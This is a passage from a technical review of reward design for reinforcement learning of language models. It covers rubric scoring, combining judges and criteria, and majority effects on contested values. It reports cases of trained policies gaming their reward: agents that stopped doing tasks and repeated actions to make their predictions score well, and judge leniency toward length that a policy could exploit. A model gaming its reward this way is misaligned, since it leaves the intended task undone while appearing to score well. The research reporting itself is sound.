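where Φ is the same Gaussian function as in the sign formula. The reward is the value of z that best explains the response's whole pattern of verdicts, given a Gaussian prior that pulls it towards zero. A small network predicts each criterion's difficulty and discrimination from its text, and new verdicts update the network as the policy changes.

Suppose two criteria have a discrimination of 1 and difficulties of 0 and 2, and the prior has a variance of 1. A response that satisfies only the harder criterion gets a reward of 0.62, and one that satisfies only the easier criterion gets 0.43. If the difficulties are 0 and −2 instead, satisfying only the harder criterion gets the lower reward, −0.62, and satisfying only the easier one gets −0.43. In both cases, the more surprising verdict affects the reward more, which is risky because a surprising verdict is also more likely to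 be a mistake.

Yazdani and colleagues trained Qwen3.5-4B on four sets of medical, scientific and general tasks, with GPT-5.5 as the judge. The trained policy satisfied 1.7 percentage points more of the criteria than one trained on points totals. For two other policies, the differences were −0.2 and +0.1 points, and each condition had only one training run. The method can also choose the most informative criteria to check. When the judge checked only half of the criteria, the method's average stayed within 0.1 points of ordinary GRPO with the full rubric.

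They tested how well the method resists errors in the verdicts, using stored responses and without training a policy. They corrupted the verdicts and measured how closely the resulting advantages matched the direction of those from clean verdicts, where 100% means the same direction. The table compares the method with a simple count of satisfied criteria at a corruption level of 0.20. A setting is a combination of dataset, policy and group size, and the last two columns leave out settings with no clear difference.

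| Where the errors fall | Average difference (points) | Settings ahead | Settings behind |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% of the criteria, both directions | +5.1 | 19 | 0 |
| The least discriminating criteria | +2.0 | 8 | 0 |
| All criteria, too lenient | +0.7 | 15 | 0 |
| All criteria, both directions | −0.8 | 0 | 17 |
| Too lenient towards longer responses | −1.2 | 0 | 19 |

The method works best when only some criteria are unreliable, because it can learn to give those less weight. Even then, much of the damage remains. On the medical data, with errors in 30% of the criteria, the similarity was 55.7% for the method and 49.7% for the simple count. If errors affect all criteria equally, the method has no reliable ones to favour. Leniency towards long responses makes the criteria agree with one another, so the model can treat length as quality. The tested version estimated difficulty and discrimination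 directly from the corrupted verdicts, whereas the training runs used the network that takes the criteria as input.

A policy can learn to exploit the kind of error in that last row, but there was no sign of this in the training runs. Policies trained with the method wrote shorter responses than those trained on points totals in all 12 combinations of dataset and policy.

A judge can repeat most of its verdicts and still rank the responses differently, whichever way the trainer adds the verdicts up. GPT-5.5 gave the same verdict on a criterion about 95% of the time when asked again, but only 70.6% of pairs of responses with different points totals kept the same order. The new method raised this to 73.1%. Responses to the same prompt typically differ on only a few criteria, so one changed verdict can swap their order. In the groups Yazdani and colleagues examined, 52% to 81% of criteria had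 the same verdict for every response and so did not affect the differences in points.

The choice of criteria matters even more. Splitting each rubric into two random halves and ranking the same responses with each half gave rank correlations of only 0.12 to 0.27 with points totals and 0.25 to 0.28 with item response theory, where 1 means identical rankings. Correlations this low suggest that a different, equally reasonable list of criteria would often reinforce different responses, even though half a rubric is less precise than a whole one.

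## Combining several criteria or judges

A trainer who uses several criteria or judges has to turn their scores into a single advantage for each response. The usual method multiplies each score by a weight, adds the results and standardizes the total within the group. A score's influence then depends on how much it varies within the group as well as on its weight, so a score that barely varies has little effect on the comparison.

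### The score with the largest spread dominates

Suppose accuracy scores run from 0 to 1 with a weight of 0.8, and style scores run from 0 to 10 with a weight of 0.2. In one group, accuracy has a standard deviation of 0.1 and style has a standard deviation of 1. Weighting reduces these to 0.08 and 0.2. If the two scores are uncorrelated, style accounts for 0.2²/(0.08² + 0.2²) = 86% of the variance of the total, although it has a quarter of accuracy's weight.

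*MO-GRPO* proves more generally that when the criteria are uncorrelated, each one's correlation with the advantage is its weighted standard deviation divided by the standard deviation of the total reward. In this example, the correlation is 0.93 for style and 0.37 for accuracy. Dividing by the group's standard deviation rescales both criteria equally, so it doesn't cause the imbalance, and Dr. GRPO, which skips that division, has the same problem.

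In an experiment in *MO-GRPO*, a 3-billion-parameter Llama model learned to translate English into Chinese with one reward for accuracy and another, more variable one for readability. The share of its outputs that weren't in Chinese rose from 14.7% to 68.7% with GRPO and 70.7% with Dr. GRPO. When the two rewards had equal influence instead, the share fell to 5.6%. But adding a large penalty for writing in the wrong language cut it to 1.2% with either GRPO or Dr. GRPO, so much of the damage came from using a readability score that didn't check the language.

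### When every response fails the main task

Dividing by the standard deviation does matter when the main criterion ties. Suppose all eight answers to a problem are wrong, so each gets 0 for correctness. Seven get 0.70 for style and the eighth gets 0.71. The total has a standard deviation of 0.0033, and the eighth answer's advantage is

(0.71 − 0.70125) / 0.0033 = +2.65

Suppose eight answers are all right or all wrong, and the eighth scores 0.01 higher on style than the other seven, which tie. After division by the group's standard deviation, the eighth answer gets the same advantage as a lone correct answer would. Without the division, its advantage would be 0.009, compared with 0.875 for a lone correct answer. Cutting the weight of style to a tenth changes nothing, because the weight cancels in the division. In a group with both right and wrong answers, a style gap of 0.01 has little effect.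 Style therefore determines the advantages on prompts that the policy always fails or always solves.

*The Dark Room in the Reward Channel* (Wang, 2026) shows that this can ruin a training run. The experiments used Qwen3 models as agents in ALFWorld, a text simulation of household chores, where completing a task earns 10 points. At each step, the agent also predicted features of its next observation. A program scored the prediction, and the agent received an extra reward of 0.1 times the change in that score since the previous step. Increases and decreases cancel over an episode, so the extra reward could add at most 0.1 to the total.

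Training collapsed in all eleven runs that kept both the prediction reward and the division, nine on ALFWorld and two on WebShop, a shopping simulation. On ALFWorld, the agents ended up predicting almost perfectly but completing almost no tasks. An agent can easily predict what it will see next if it stays put. In a replay, a collapsed agent mostly repeated its previous action and visited an average of 1.25 locations per episode, compared with 4.6 for a healthy one.

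Lowering the coefficient from 0.1 to 0.01 didn't help. The largest advantages in failed groups stayed at about 7. (They could exceed the usual limit for groups of four because the software standardized all the steps of the four episodes together.)

The table shows how a 4-billion-parameter model performed on 140 ALFWorld tasks after different kinds of training.

| Prediction reward | Treatment of the advantages | Tasks completed |
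|---|---|---|
| No | Divided by the standard deviation | 42.9% |
| Yes | Divided by the standard deviation | 0.7% |
| Yes | Not divided | 52.9% |
| No | Not divided | 57.9% |
| Yes | Divided, with failed groups left out | 40.7% |

Each row describes one run, but the collapse is far too large to be due to chance. Two more runs without the prediction reward completed 40.7% and 48.6% of tasks, and a second run with the reward and the division completed none. WebShop showed the same pattern, with success at 60.0% without the prediction reward, 0.5% with both the reward and the division, and 57.5% with the reward but not the division. Even without the division, the prediction reward did not improve success.

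Magnification alone doesn't fully explain the collapse. When Wang replaced the prediction score with random numbers of the same variance, success late in training fell from 49.5% to 23.4%, but the agent never stopped completing tasks entirely. Unlike random numbers, the prediction score is something a policy can influence, by learning to make its observations more predictable. The collapse was also hard to reverse. When Wang resumed a collapsed run without the division, the agent completed no tasks in the next 50 training steps.

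### Standardizing each criterion before adding

The method in *MO-GRPO* standardizes each criterion within the group and then adds the results. Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *GDPO*, do the same but include weights:

Aᵢ = Σₖ wₖ (rᵢₖ − mₖ) / sₖ

Here mₖ and sₖ are the group's mean and standard deviation on criterion k. GDPO then standardizes these sums across the whole batch. A criterion's units no longer matter, and its weight no longer cancels when the answers tie on every other criterion. In the group of eight wrong answers, a style weight of 0.1 gives the eighth answer an advantage of +0.265 before the batch-level step, instead of +2.65.

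Liu, Dong and colleagues trained a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model to call software tools, with one reward for correct calls and another for following the required format. The table shows averages over five runs.

| Method | Accuracy | Correct format |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 30.2% | 76.3% |
| GRPO without division | 29.3% | 0% |
| GDPO | 32.8% | 80.7% |

Removing the division fixed training for Wang's agents, but here it stopped the model from learning the format, probably because the correctness reward ranged from −3 to 3 and the format reward only from 0 to 1. When all responses in a group have the same correctness score, dividing gives the format reward full weight. This helps if the smaller reward is accurate and the trainer wants the behaviour it measures.

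Liu, Dong and colleagues attribute GDPO's gains to its ability to distinguish more combinations of rewards, but one of their examples doesn't work. They state that GDPO would give nonzero advantages to three responses that score 1, 1 and 0 on one criterion and 0, 0 and 1 on another. Every total is 1, so GRPO's advantages are all zero. With equal weights, however, the two sets of standardized scores are opposites, so GDPO's advantages are zero too.

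Standardizing each criterion separately can also magnify noise. Olaleye, Moribo and colleagues (2026), in *Whitened Advantage Summation Policy Optimization*, prove that this effectively divides each criterion's weight by that criterion's standard deviation on each prompt, so a criterion gains the most weight on prompts where it varies least. Suppose a judge scores accuracy and tone with equal weights, and its errors have a standard deviation of 0.1 on both. In one group, true accuracy has a standard deviation of 1 and true tone only 0.05. Standardizing then gives tone more extra weight than accuracy, even though the judge's errors on tone are larger than the true differences in tone.

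| | Add, then standardize | Standardize each, then add |
|---|---|---|
| Share of variance from tone | 1% | 50% |
| Share of variance from scoring error | 2% | 40% |

Four fifths of the variation in tone scores is error, yet standardizing each criterion separately gives tone as much influence as accuracy. *MO-GRPO* acknowledges that equal weighting is a problem when reward models differ in reliability. As with a single reward, the effect is small for right-or-wrong criteria in small groups.

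Wang also tried standardizing the prediction reward separately and limiting its contribution to a tenth of full size. The agents no longer collapsed, but they completed 27.9% and 32.1% of tasks in two runs, compared with 42.9% and 40.7% in the matching runs without that reward.

### Keeping small differences small

Dividing each criterion by a fixed number puts the criteria on a common scale without magnifying differences in particular groups. In a test on English-to-Japanese translation, *MO-GRPO* estimated each reward's mean and standard deviation from earlier data and kept them fixed. Neither this version nor group-level standardization neglected accuracy for readability, but the group-level version did slightly better. Fixed values can become outdated or fit some kinds of text poorly, so the trainer needs to check them during the run.

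Another option is to reward the secondary criterion only when the response succeeds at the main task. Liu, Dong and colleagues tested this on a 7-billion-parameter model that earned one reward for correct mathematical answers and another for staying under 4,000 tokens. Lowering the weight of the length reward from 1 to 0.75 or 0.5 barely changed how often the model exceeded the limit. Under GDPO, giving the length reward only for correct answers raised accuracy on the AIME competition from 53.1% to 57.7%, while the share of answers over the limit rose from 0.2% to 12.3%.

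This condition also removes the problem in the group of eight wrong answers, since every response gets zero on both criteria and the group ties. However, it makes a verifier's mistakes more harmful, because a wrongly rejected answer loses both rewards.

*CorrGRPO* (Hu, Jing and colleagues, 2026) keeps the weighted sum but divides it by the square root of the sum of all correlations between the criteria, including each criterion's correlation of 1 with itself. If only style varies, the divisor is 1 and the eighth answer's advantage stays at 0.009. The criterion with the largest weighted spread still dominates the sum. CorrGRPO had a higher average pass rate on four coding benchmarks than GRPO and GDPO at all four model sizes. The 7-billion-parameter model reached 51.5% with CorrGRPO, compared with 47.3% with GRPO and 48.9% with GDPO. GRPO and GDPO both divide by a group's standard deviation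 and CorrGRPO doesn't, so some of the gain may come from that difference rather than from the correlations.

Overlapping criteria can also distort the combined reward. If a rubric scores thoroughness, detail and completeness separately, a long answer may earn nearly the same credit three times. Olaleye and colleagues remove the overlap mathematically, but their correction can make a criterion's weight negative, which penalizes answers for meeting it. With two criteria weighted 1 and 0.3, the smaller weight turns negative when their correlation exceeds 0.55. In one mathematics run, this reduced the average format reward from 0.67 to 0.13. Merging criteria that measure nearly the same thing is safer.

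### Training with two judges

Several judges can also score the same criteria. In *Judging the Judges*, Liu, Harrington and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-4B-Base on medical and scientific questions, using GRPO with eight responses per question. A judge used a rubric to give each response one overall rating. The researchers compared five judges individually, then tested a method called RaRE on pairs of them.

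RaRE first weights each judge by its confidence. Judges rate from 1 to 5, and RaRE uses the probability a judge assigns to each rating. If this distribution has variance V, the judge's weight is 1/(1 + V). Suppose one judge is certain of a 4, while another is split evenly between a 2 and a 4. Their mean ratings are 4 and 3, and their weights are 1 and 0.5. The combined rating is the weighted average, (4 + 0.5 × 3)/1.5 ≈ 3.67, instead of the plain average of 3.5.

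RaRE then applies a *disagreement mask*. If the two ratings differ by more than a set fraction of the scale, the trainer replaces the response's reward with the average reward of the unmasked responses in its group. This makes the response's advantage zero, so the response has no direct effect on the update. The threshold was 30% of the scale (1.2 points) for medicine and 40% for science.

The table shows scores out of 100 on HealthBench, a set of health conversations, and GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult multiple-choice science questions.

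| Source of the reward | HealthBench | GPQA Diamond |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini-2.5-flash-lite | 29.6 | 36.0 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 33.8 | 34.5 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 33.9 | 40.0 |
| Best of the five single judges | 33.9 | 40.6 |
| Gemini and DeepSeek, plain average | 30.7 | 36.3 |
| DeepSeek and GPT-4o-mini, weighted by confidence | 33.0 | 37.2 |
| DeepSeek and GPT-4o-mini, weighted and masked | 36.4 | 41.2 |

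The full method scored highest on both benchmarks, while the plain average scored below the best single judge. But the two methods used different pairs of judges, and the plain average's pair included the weakest judge on HealthBench. The full method's 0.6-point lead on GPQA Diamond is not statistically significant over five training runs. Its lead on HealthBench is larger. GPT-4o-mini was both a training judge and the original grader, but the HealthBench lead remained when GLM-5.3-Flash, a judge from another model family, regraded the answers.

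Liu, Harrington and colleagues call the mask the most effective part of the method, but their results don't clearly support this. For the pair of DeepSeek and GPT-4o-mini, removing the mask lowered the HealthBench score by 3.4 points, while replacing the confidence weighting with a plain average lowered it by 6.9. When GPT-4o-mini alone supplied the reward, adding a two-judge mask raised the score only from 33.9 to 34.2.

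The results also jump around as the threshold changes. On a sample of 1,000 HealthBench questions, training on Gemini and DeepSeek's average gave these scores:

| Threshold | Responses masked | Score |
|---|---|---|
| No mask | 0% | 31.4 |
| 35% of the scale | 2% | 27.3 |
| 30% | 5% | 33.0 |
| 25% | 9% | 30.1 |
| 15% | 14% | 25.1 |

It's hard to see why masking 2% of responses would lower the score by four points when masking 5% raises it by nearly two. Differences between training runs probably account for much of this variation, and the confidence intervals on HealthBench don't include them. The 30% threshold still performed well on separate questions, where the full method scored 36.2.

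### What the mask throws away

The mask makes sense if disagreement means that neither rating is reliable. To check, Liu, Harrington and colleagues examined 25,600 responses from four further runs with GPT-4o-mini and a newer DeepSeek model as judges. The mask removed 25% of them, and GPT-4o-mini had given the higher rating in 99.6% of those cases. Random errors would have gone in both directions, so most of these disagreements arose because GPT-4o-mini was the more lenient judge.

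A constant difference in leniency between judges cancels out of the advantages when their ratings are simply averaged, but it affects the mask, which compares raw ratings. Suppose GPT-4o-mini rates responses one point higher than DeepSeek on average within a group. If it rates a response 1.3 points higher than DeepSeek does, the gap exceeds the medical threshold and the response is masked, although the judges differ by only 0.3 points relative to their group averages. If it rates a response one point lower, the response is kept, although the judges differ by two points on the same relative scale. Subtracting each judge's group mean before comparing the ratings would correct this.

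Weighting judges by confidence has a related flaw. The weights vary between responses, so a response scores higher when the more lenient judge is also the more confident one.

Liu, Harrington and colleagues describe two masked responses in detail. One answered a question about whether doctors may override a child's refusal to donate bone marrow to her mother. The rubric required the answer to say that they should not, but the response argued that doing so could be justified. GPT-4o-mini rated it 4.99 and DeepSeek rated it 1.96. The other response chose the correct hormone in a physiology question but left out a mechanism that the rubric required. GPT-4o-mini rated it 4.00 and DeepSeek rated it 2.63.

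In both cases the rubric was clear and the stricter judge applied it more faithfully, so the mask discarded a justified penalty. Two examples are too few to show how common this is, but Liu, Harrington and colleagues warn that the mask could remove cases where only one judge notices a safety problem. The mask also keeps responses that both judges misjudge in the same way, which happens often when judges' errors are correlated.

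The HealthBench results show no clear sign that the mask made the model worse at handling emergencies. On 132 prompts describing definite emergencies, the policy trained with RaRE scored 3.4 points below the untrained model, but the policies trained with a single judge also scored lower, by 1.1 points with DeepSeek and 4.9 with GPT-4o-mini. On prompts where the urgency depended on further details, the RaRE policy gained 18.2 points, slightly more than either single-judge policy.

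Liu, Harrington and colleagues also tried to reuse the masked responses later in training, without success. However, they rescored the responses using changes in the policy's own probabilities instead of judging their quality again, so the failure doesn't show that the responses were useless for training.

A trainer can check what masking removes by having an expert or a stronger judge rate a sample of the masked responses. If one of the original judges is usually right, it's better to use that judge's rating than to drop the response. If neither is reliable, masking is reasonable. If experts disagree too, the judges' disagreement may reflect a real difference of opinion, which masking would remove from training.

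## Training on values and preferences about which people disagree

The methods described so far assume that each response has a true score, but a response to a question such as whether adult children owe their parents care may not have one.

### Telling disagreement from error

Errors and disagreements can look the same in a table of ratings. Suppose three people label each post as offensive or not. If the population agrees about every post but each person mislabels 10% of them, the three labels will be split on 27% of posts. If the population divides 60 to 40 on every post, the labels will be split on 72%. A single two-to-one split could come from either cause. *Majority Vote Silences Minority Values* (2026), a study of labels for hateful and offensive posts, acknowledges this limit in its own data, which has three labels per post.

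Asking the same raters again separates mistakes from disagreement better than asking more raters once, because people tend not to repeat a slip but mostly keep a considered view. Differences that persist between raters are either real disagreement or a lasting misunderstanding of the instructions, and asking raters for their reasons can help distinguish these. Averaging over more raters brings the score closer to the truth when they differ because of errors, but when they disagree it only gives a more precise estimate of how opinion divides.

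According to *PluriHarms* (2026), a benchmark of human judgments about AI harm, traditional approaches often treat disagreements between annotators as noise and average them out, although annotators' beliefs systematically affect what they label as toxic. Dropping responses on which judges disagree, as Liu, Harrington and colleagues do, would remove many contested cases.

### How a 60% majority becomes the only answer

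Suppose again that 60% of raters like response A, the other 40% like response B, and one randomly chosen rater gives each response a 1 or a 0. A's average reward is then 0.2 higher than B's, so the reward acts like the output of a verifier that detects A with J = 0.2.

The small gap slows training but doesn't change the final result. According to Rad and colleagues' equation for two responses without a KL penalty, moving from 50% A to 90% A takes about six times as long as it would if everyone preferred A, and moving from 90% to 99% takes about sixteen times as long. With enough training, the policy always gives A, and it would do so even if the split were 51 to 49.

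If 60% of raters prefer response A and 40% prefer response B, any method that maximizes average approval will favor always giving A. That satisfies 60% of raters, whereas giving A and B in proportion to their support satisfies only 0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4 = 52% on average. But if the same 40% of raters are in the minority on every prompt, the trained policy never gives them the response they prefer.

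When raters like several responses equally, the policy's starting probabilities determine which one becomes dominant. The policy samples common answers more often, so those answers receive more of the updates. Suppose a policy has three acceptable answers to a question about end-of-life care, which make up 40%, 35% and 25% of its acceptable responses. In Rad and colleagues' model, an answer gains share if its share is above the sum of the squared shares, which here is 0.345. At first, the two most common answers gain and the third loses. As the most common answer grows, the sum rises, and the second answer starts to lose as well. The effect weakens as unacceptable answers disappear, so it would take very long training for the most common answer to displace the others completely.

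Chance can have a similar effect. If raters like A and B equally and there is no other response, the expected update is zero, but each finite group still moves the policy a little toward one or the other. Once one response becomes very rare, the policy hardly ever samples it, so it has little chance to recover.

These predictions come from a simplified model of the policy. The experiments behind it used Python problems and measured how many the policy solved, so they confirm the role of J but don't show whether minority views disappear. *The Pluralistic Moral Gap* (2025) offers indirect evidence from real moral dilemmas. Language models' judgments matched people's on dilemmas where people mostly agreed. On contested dilemmas, the models failed to capture the range of views and tended towards the majority opinion. The study compared finished models with people, so it can't show that reinforcement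 learning caused the gap.

### What a KL penalty preserves

A KL penalty stops the policy before it reaches 100% A. Vojnovic and Yun (2025), in *What is the Alignment Objective of GRPO?*, work out where it stops by treating GRPO as a rule for combining the preferences in the rewards with those of the reference model. For two possible responses, their condition for the end point is

x × (1 − (1 − x)g/β) = x₀

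where x is the final share of A, x₀ is the reference model's share of A, β is the penalty coefficient and g is the strength of the preference for A.

The value of g depends on the group size. In groups of two, standardization gives +1 to the higher score and −1 to the lower one, whatever the gap between them, so g is the probability that A outscores B minus the probability that B outscores A. With one random rater per response, this difference is 0.6 × 0.6 − 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.2. In very large groups, g is the gap in average reward divided by the standard deviation of the rewards.

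The table applies this condition to the 60/40 example, with a reference model that gives each response half the time. In the last column, the reward is the share of all raters who like the response, so A always scores 0.6 and B always scores 0.4.

| β | Groups of two, one rater per response | Large groups, one rater per response | Large groups, average of all raters |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 98% A | 99% A | over 99.9% A |
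| 0.04 | 91% A | 95% A | over 99.9% A |
| 0.2 | 71% A | 81% A | 99% A |
| 1 | 55% A | 60% A | 85% A |

Asking more raters makes the policy more one-sided. With one rater per response, the rewards vary a lot because raters differ, and dividing by that large standard deviation keeps g small. Averaging over all raters removes that variation. The standard deviation then depends only on the gap between 0.6 and 0.4, so dividing by it cancels the gap. A split of 51 to 49 would therefore give the same last column.

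Without the division, training with large groups ends at the values in the groups-of-two column, regardless of how many raters score each response. The share of A increases with the size of the majority. At β = 0.04, it is 91% for a 60/40 split and 98% for a unanimous preference.

The form of the penalty also affects the result. Standard reinforcement learning from human feedback multiplies each response's reference probability by exp(reward/β). At β = 0.04, this favours A by e⁵, or about 148 to 1, so the policy gives A 99.3% of the time. Vojnovic and Yun show that the gradient of GRPO's original penalty behaves like that of the reverse KL divergence, which pushes back harder when the policy stops giving a response that the reference model gives often. B therefore keeps a 9% share without the division.

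However, B keeps this share because the reference model often gives it, not because 40% of raters like it. If the reference model gave A only 10% of the time, the same calculation would put A's final share at 82%. So the KL penalty preserves the reference model's range of answers, which may differ from the public's. Setting the penalty to zero, now a common default, removes this effect. The analysis also assumes that training reaches its end point and that the policy can set the probabilities for each prompt independently.

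### Losing the strength of a preference

Suppose one prompt asks for a birthday greeting, and a panel's average scores are 6.1 for half the responses and 6.0 for the rest. Another asks for help emptying an elderly parent's bank account, and the panel gives a 9 to the half of the responses that refuse and a 1 to the half that help. Standardization, which divides by each group's standard deviation, makes the advantages +1 and −1 on both prompts. Without the division, they are ±0.05 for the greeting and ±4 for the theft. In a batch with 95 prompts like the greeting and five like the theft, those five contribute 5% of the total absolute advantage with the division and 81% without it.

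Standardization can also erase differences in how strongly raters hold their preferences. Suppose 60% of raters prefer A by one point, scoring it 6 and B 5, while 40% prefer B by four points, scoring it 5 and A 1. A's average is 4 and B's is 5. If one random rater scores the whole group, standardization gives every rater's preference the same size, so training favors A because more raters prefer it. Without dividing by the standard deviation, training favors B, because 0.4 × 4 is more than 0.6 × 1.

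Which response wins can even depend on the size of the group. If a different random rater scores each response, A still wins in groups of two, where only the order of the scores matters. In a group of eight split evenly between A and B, B has the higher expected standardized advantage because its average score is higher. In this example, choosing a group size means choosing between majority rule and average satisfaction, though few trainers would think of it that way.

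There are good reasons to give preferences equal weight. One person's four-point gap may mean no more than another's one-point gap, and without equal weighting, a rater who always uses the ends of the scale would have more influence. Raters who know that large gaps count for more could exaggerate. A reward model may also spread its scores more widely on some topics for reasons unrelated to their importance. Everyday preferences about tone are each weak, but they affect far more conversations than moral emergencies do.

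On the other hand, scoring error is more likely to reverse a small difference than a large one, and even an accurate small difference may matter little. Since all prompts train the same parameters, many weak preferences for agreeable answers could outweigh a few strong judgments that the model should refuse. A trainer who has reason to consider some prompts more important can divide scores by one standard deviation per type of task and then choose a weight for each type. This is better than letting the spread of scores within a group determine the weights.

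### Overconfidence about uncertain outcomes

The vote-counting effect also appears when a model predicts something uncertain. In *Uncalibrated Reasoning*, Bereket and Leskovec (2025) trained models to state the probability of a yes-or-no outcome. The reward was the logarithm of the probability the model gave to the actual outcome. An honest forecast maximizes this reward on average.

Suppose the true probability is 0.7, half the group predicts 0.7 and half predicts 0.8. A single outcome scores the whole group.

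| Outcome | Chance | Reward for 0.7 | Reward for 0.8 | Advantage of 0.8 without division | Advantage of 0.8 with division |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | 70% | −0.36 | −0.22 | +0.07 | +1 |
| No | 30% | −1.20 | −1.61 | −0.20 | −1 |

Without the division, the overconfident forecast has an average advantage of 0.7 × 0.067 − 0.3 × 0.203 = −0.014, so training moves towards the correct 0.7. With the division, the average is 0.7 − 0.3 = +0.4, because the large penalty for a confident mistake becomes the same size as the small gain for a confident success. By the same arithmetic, training then favours 0.9 over 0.8, and continues towards still higher forecasts.

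Bereket and Leskovec first trained a minimal model on 10,000 simulated questions in 20 categories, each with its own true probability. With GRPO, the model ended up predicting 1% wherever the true probability was below one half and 99% wherever it was above. They then trained Qwen3-4B on real gene-editing experiments to predict whether reducing one gene's activity would strongly affect a cell. Calibration error is the average gap between predicted probabilities and observed frequencies.

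| Method | Calibration error, simulated | Calibration error, genes | Accuracy, genes |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 0.239 | 0.292 | 67% |
| GRPO without division | 0.002 | 0.036 | 68% |
| PPO | 0.005 | 0.038 | 67% |

Accuracy here only records whether the forecast was on the right side of 50%, so it hides the problem. The gene comparison puts GRPO at somewhat of a disadvantage because it uses the epoch at which the other methods scored best, and GRPO's validation reward had begun to fall much earlier. The simulated result doesn't have this complication. By the end of training, the accuracy figures show no sign of the slower optimization that Ge and colleagues consider a drawback of removing the division.

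Neither experiment involved opinions, though Bereket and Leskovec name preference modelling as a case where outcomes are uncertain. Their result suggests that a model trained on one random person's verdict per prompt would predict near-unanimous agreement when the actual majority is 70%. Removing the division by the group's standard deviation should prevent this. Scoring the forecast against the share measured in a survey should also prevent it, because the target is then the same every time, but this requires a survey for each training question.

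### Weighing people whose interests conflict

Some tasks need a single answer for several people. A judge that scores a travel plan for a group has to estimate how well the plan serves each traveller and also decide whose satisfaction counts for how much. Zheng and colleagues model its score as

Σ (wᵢ + ηᵢ)(uᵢ + δᵢ) + ε

where wᵢ is the intended weight of person i, uᵢ is that person's true satisfaction, ηᵢ is the drift in the weight, δᵢ is the error in estimating satisfaction and ε is any other error. The variance of the score then splits into a part from the estimates, a part from the drifting weights and a remainder that includes their interaction. If the drift is similar for all n people, the part from the weights is

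n²/(n − 1) × (variance of a weight) × (variance of satisfaction between people)

Drifting weights matter most when the plan serves one traveller well and another badly, which is also when the choice of weights matters morally. They make no difference if the plan pleases everyone equally.

The table shows how the number of travellers affected scores in the rewording test described earlier, for medium- and high-quality plans. The last column uses data from Gemini-3-Flash alone, which reported a weight and a satisfaction score for each traveller. The column compares the typical shift caused by changing weights with the standard deviation of scores across rewordings of the same plan.

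| Travellers | Variance across rewordings, three judges | Typical shift from changing weights |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.59 | 2.6% |
| 3 | 0.84 | 9.4% |
| 5 | 1.28 | 10.7% |
| 8 | 1.10 | 14.4% |

Both columns grow, but changing weights explained only 2% to 7% of the variance, so most of the instability came from judging how satisfied the travellers would be. The formula does not guarantee growth. Each weight is smaller when there are more people, and if weights drift by a constant percentage, the part of the variance from the weights shrinks in proportion to 1/(n − 1).

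The remedy, DecompR, fixes the weights before the judge sees any response. A program counts each traveller's strict requirements, softer wishes and conflicts with others, and gives more weight to people who are harder to satisfy. The judge then assesses the plan for one traveller at a time, while software checks facts such as prices. In one example, a traveller with four strict requirements gets a weight of 0.67 and the other two get 0.09 and 0.24. If their satisfaction scores are 0.40, 0.95 and 0.80, the plan scores 0.72 with equal weights but 0.55 with the fixed weights, because the most constrained traveller is the least satisfied.

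For Gemini with eight travellers, a single overall score had a variance of 1.57 across rewordings. Scoring each traveller separately, with weights chosen by the judge, reduced this to 0.96. Fixing the weights reduced it to 0.75, and weighting all travellers equally reduced it to 0.72.

Zheng and colleagues then used GRPO to train a 30-billion-parameter Qwen model on 6,000 travel requests and tested it on 650 others.

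| Reward | Group utility | Group fairness |
|---|---|---|
| No reinforcement learning | 6.17 | 48.1 |
| One overall score | 6.50 | 46.4 |
| Rubric | 6.31 | 46.6 |
| Checklist | 6.28 | 46.2 |
| DecompR | 7.07 | 49.8 |

Only DecompR improved both fairness and utility, and the other three rewards made the plans less fair than before training. DecompR's lead over the single overall score in fairness rises from 2.7% on easy tasks to 11.2% on hard ones, but its lead in utility falls from 11.2% to 5.8%. Zheng and colleagues' claim that its advantage grows with difficulty is therefore true only of fairness. No training run used separate scores with equal weights, so the gain may come largely from the separate scoring and the fact-checking.

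Fixed weights still have the advantage that people can inspect and dispute them. These particular weights favour whoever lists the most requirements, which may suit a wheelchair user on a group holiday but would be an odd way to settle a dispute about abortion. Extending the method from travel to moral questions would require a different rule, and software couldn't check most of the judgments.

### Giving each group of people its own baseline

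When people don't need to share an answer, a model can give them different ones. Wang, Peters and colleagues (2026), in *Personalized Group Relative Policy Optimization for Heterogenous Preference Alignment*, sort users into clusters with similar preferences and keep a running mean μ and standard deviation σ of each cluster's past rewards. Their method, P-GRPO, gives a response with reward r an advantage of

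(r − μ) / σ

The P-GRPO paper argues that GRPO mixes users with different reward distributions and so favours the majority. But in the setup it describes, all the responses in a group are for one user, so GRPO already compares them by that user's preferences. P-GRPO changes the baseline and the size of the advantages by using the mean and standard deviation of a cluster's rewards instead of the group's. If a cluster has a mean of 0.3 and a standard deviation of 0.1, a group with rewards from 0.45 to 0.55 gets advantages from +1.5 to +2.5, and even its worst response becomes more likely. The updates are also noisier, because the baseline ignores how easy the prompt is. But reward gaps on different prompts keep their relative sizes within each cluster, and groups whose rewards are all equal can still affect the policy.

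The main test asked Qwen3-8B to predict which film a user would watch next.

| Method | Accuracy | Gap between best- and worst-served cluster |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 71.9% | 12.5 points |
| GRPO standardized by cluster within each batch | 73.7% | 11.2 points |
| Variational Preference Learning | 75.3% | 23.2 points |
| P-GRPO | 75.7% | 11.3 points |

Variational Preference Learning, an earlier method that infers each user's preferences, raised average accuracy almost as much as P-GRPO but nearly doubled the gap between clusters. P-GRPO's gain over GRPO is statistically significant across test questions, though the significance test doesn't account for variation between training runs. The gain depended on how users were clustered, since assigning them to clusters at random removed it.

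The other tests used music and book reviews. In the book test, the "clusters" were star ratings instead of groups of people. Wang and colleagues warn that personalization on matters of opinion could reinforce users' existing views and contribute to polarization, and that consistent behaviour may be better for facts and safety. Separate baselines also can't determine what a model should do when one user's request affects someone else.

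### Experiments on moral judgments

Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Does LLM Alignment Really Need Diversity?*, trained models on MoReBench, a set of moral dilemmas with human-written rubrics, using rewards from a small judge model trained to imitate GPT-5's verdicts. They expected methods that look for a single high-reward strategy to do worse than FlowRL, which aims to produce responses with probability proportional to an exponential function of their reward. The table shows average scores over eight responses on everyday dilemmas and on questions about particular ethical theories.

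| Method | Qwen, dilemmas | Qwen, theories | Llama, dilemmas | Llama, theories |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 0.37 | 0.43 | 0.45 | 0.51 |
| GRPO | 0.53 | 0.54 | 0.54 | 0.57 |
| FlowRL | 0.61 | 0.65 | 0.60 | 0.70 |
| DAPO | 0.67 | 0.72 | 0.72 | 0.76 |

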